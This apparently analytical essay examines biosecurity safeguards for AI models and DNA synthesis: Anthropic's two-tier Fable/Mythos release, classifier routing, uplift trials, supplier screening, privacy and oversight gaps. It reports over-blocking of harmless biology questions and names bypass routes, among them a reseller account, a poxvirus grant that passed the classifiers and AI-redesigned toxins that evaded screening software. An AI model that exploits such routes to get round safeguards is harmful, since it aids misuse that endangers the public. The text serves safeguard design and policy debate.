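On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, at the same price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

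Suppose a student and a vaccine researcher ask the same detailed question about a virus. The student uses Fable, and a classifier flags her question. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications pass flagged biology questions to Opus 5, an older and less capable model, so she may still get an answer. The researcher's employer has been through the Life Sciences Verification Program, so he can ask Mythos. Anthropic doesn't have to guess either person's intent from the question alone.

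This arrangement makes false alarms less disruptive, which lets the company flag questions more readily. The company launched the first version of Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a new classifier, introduced that August, that reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The change was meant mainly to help people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. The safeguards still caught questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

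An 85% fall doesn't show how many of the remaining flags are mistakes. The company deliberately blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, to leave a margin for error. A change of model can also disrupt legitimate work. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record which model answered and when the model changed, since they might otherwise be unable to reproduce their results.

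Verification can also miss a dangerous person at a legitimate organisation, because it mostly checks the organisation. In 2025 Anthropic said that it manually vetted users who were exempt from its classifiers, examining whether the organisation was legitimate, followed the rules and kept its information secure. A US Army laboratory scientist like the one the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters might well have passed. The vetting still greatly reduces the number of people who can ask the most dangerous questions, and Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days by default, so it can investigate what a verified user has been doing.

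Anthropic now believes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Its classifiers did little or nothing in three of its five biological cases, largely because they are designed mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. In one case, a customer of an illicit reseller took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research with Opus 5. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal focused on weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow beneficial research of this kind and prevent harm.

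### How much does AI help a novice?

This effort is worthwhile only if AI makes an attack easier, and the best direct experiment found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with help from AI models or with only the internet. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

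The trial doesn't rule out useful help from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect.

Tests on paper or on a computer give more worrying results. In one comparison, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, an AI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes this test as substantially more informative than two older ones, because it covers practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. But answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than doing the experiment.

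The models in Hong's trial are also well over a year old. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* finds that models' biological ability has risen clearly across generations, even when refusals count against a model's score. In August 2026 Anthropic said Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone trying to make a weapon.

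*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newest evidence, from trials in which teams of experts had 16 hours to complete a difficult research task with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. Novices may miss such mistakes where an expert can notice them, so we can't assume that novices would save as much time.

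AI help with biology is therefore probably growing, though nobody can say how much it raises the chance of a successful attack. Outside checks would help, since the companies have most of the evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, even though it gave outsiders a nearly finished version to assess for other dangers.

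### How DNA suppliers screen orders

A person who has a good plan for making a pathogen still needs materials. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want as a string of letters, and the supplier makes the molecule and posts it. Suppliers that screen usually do it like this:

1. They check who the customer is, where they work, and whether they appear on a sanctions list. This is a know-your-customer check, like those that cloud companies make.
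2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If it finds a close match, a biologist works out whether the match matters.
4. If it does, the supplier asks what the DNA is for and may want proof that a safety committee has approved the work.
5. The supplier fills the order or refuses it. In the United States it can also contact the FBI.

Many false alarms arise because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless ones. The bacterium that causes anthrax, for example, has close relatives in soil, and most of its genes have nothing to do with disease. Software that looks for any resemblance will flag many harmless orders, but requiring exact matches would miss altered sequences.

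Suppliers don't routinely publish how many orders they flag or how many of those flags turn out to be false. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a month and flags 2% of them. If a biologist needs 15 minutes to review each flag, the reviews take 500 hours a month, which is full-time work for three or four people. A large company can afford that, but a competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner.

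Few suppliers are under a general legal duty to screen:

- **United States.** A framework published in 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Early in 2026 two senators introduced a bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, that would make screening compulsory.
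- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary.
- **European Union.** The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. They can't bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

Export controls and laws on dangerous pathogens also restrict some sequences, whether or not a supplier has promised to screen.

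Most large suppliers screen anyway. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to check every customer and every gene they sell, and the group has estimated that they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can buy from one of them, though he may have to wait longer or pay more. Some laboratories also own machines that make short pieces of DNA, and may not need a supplier.

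Tests have found weaknesses even among suppliers that screen. Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled their orders for material from the 1918 influenza virus, in a test the FBI had approved. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that screening software could miss toxins that AI had redesigned. The team warned the software's makers before publishing, and updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. It is encouraging that the developers fixed most of the problem quickly, but screening has to keep up with AI.

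### Fewer people, at a more revealing moment

Both systems have a large advantage over a freedom tag because a plotter has to approach the supplier. Suppose 80 of Bostrom's 8,000 plotters try to order DNA in a given year, from suppliers with 800,000 other customers. About one customer in 10,000 is then a plotter, a hundred times the share in the general population. A check that catches all 80 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other customers would produce ten false alarms for each true one. The same check on all of humanity would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

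AI companies gain less this way because more than a billion people use their products. But most false alarms at AI companies and DNA suppliers do little harm, and nobody has to send an officer to find out whether the customer is dangerous. A wrongly flagged student gets an answer from a weaker model, and a wrongly flagged DNA order arrives a few days late.

AI companies and DNA suppliers can also act in time to prevent misuse. A classifier can stop an answer while the model is still writing it, and a DNA supplier can hold a parcel until its biologist has finished checking the order. This works even against people who aren't afraid of punishment, because it doesn't rely on deterrence.

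The cost is modest as well. Suppose an AI company sends one in a thousand of its 500,000 daily flags to a person, who spends ten minutes on each. That takes about 83 hours a day, enough to occupy roughly a dozen reviewers for a working day. Investigations like the chikungunya case take far longer, but there are few of them. The greater harm is probably to scientists who get worse help than they could have had, perhaps with a treatment for the same disease the classifier is meant to guard against.

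### Privacy and private policing

A company has to keep conversations to catch misuse that develops over several of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps them for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and the same rule applies to Fable. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the company's reasons are to catch new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and misuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false alarms. Forrester also points out that a White House framework for sharing new models with the government uses the same 30-day period, so customers may wonder who else could see their data.

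Thirty days is short compared with the eight years that the DNA consortium's members agree to keep records. But a chatbot's records can be far more revealing, because people ask about their health, marriages and legal troubles, whereas a DNA order mostly reveals what a laboratory is working on. Companies have some answers to this privacy problem. Anthropic is developing a system that runs automated checks on data stored on a business customer's own computers, and until it is ready, Anthropic allows some customers to avoid having their data retained. SecureDNA, a free screening service, uses cryptography to compare orders with a list of hazards without learning the customer's sequence. Garfinkel hoped that something similar would be possible with other kinds of surveillance.

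Mission creep is already visible. Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers in May 2025 to stop people making weapons that could kill on a vast scale. By September 2026 its investigators were also pursuing fraud, propaganda, conventional weapons and attempts to copy its models, and it had added classifiers for explosives and weapons development. In one of its biological cases, a researcher was cataloguing venoms in search of painkillers, and Anthropic banned them for using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. The company is entitled to enforce that rule, but enforcing it serves a different purpose from preventing mass killing.

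A ban also punishes people without a trial. Mark can challenge his tag in court, while a banned customer usually has to appeal to the company that banned her. That matters little if she can switch to another chatbot, but it could matter a great deal to a biologist if the leading companies share their findings and all refuse her. The companies can answer that courts couldn't review millions of blocked questions, and that a business may choose its customers. OpenAI has also defended caution about calling the police, arguing that referring too many people would harm users who pose no threat. These replies are reasonable for blocked answers but less convincing for shared bans and police referrals, which are rare enough for an independent body to review.

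A customer can at least decline to use the service, but nobody could refuse a freedom tag. That makes these checks easier to justify, provided that people can still work and study without AI.

### Where the checks stop

Coverage is the main weakness of both systems. In one of Anthropic's cases, a reseller used a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, so Anthropic couldn't tell at first who was asking. Anthropic's classifiers still made a difference in another case, where a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. They confined that work to the company's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help.

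Open-weight models are a larger gap. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and the developer can't screen their questions or cut off their access. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so monitoring closed models may only delay an attacker's access to a dangerous ability. DNA screening would still apply to an attacker who used an open-weight model but had to buy the DNA, which is a good reason to have both monitoring and screening.

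Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. This protects users' privacy because it involves no monitoring, and it applies to every copy of the model. But it may remove only part of the dangerous ability, and someone with the right data could try to train the missing part back in.
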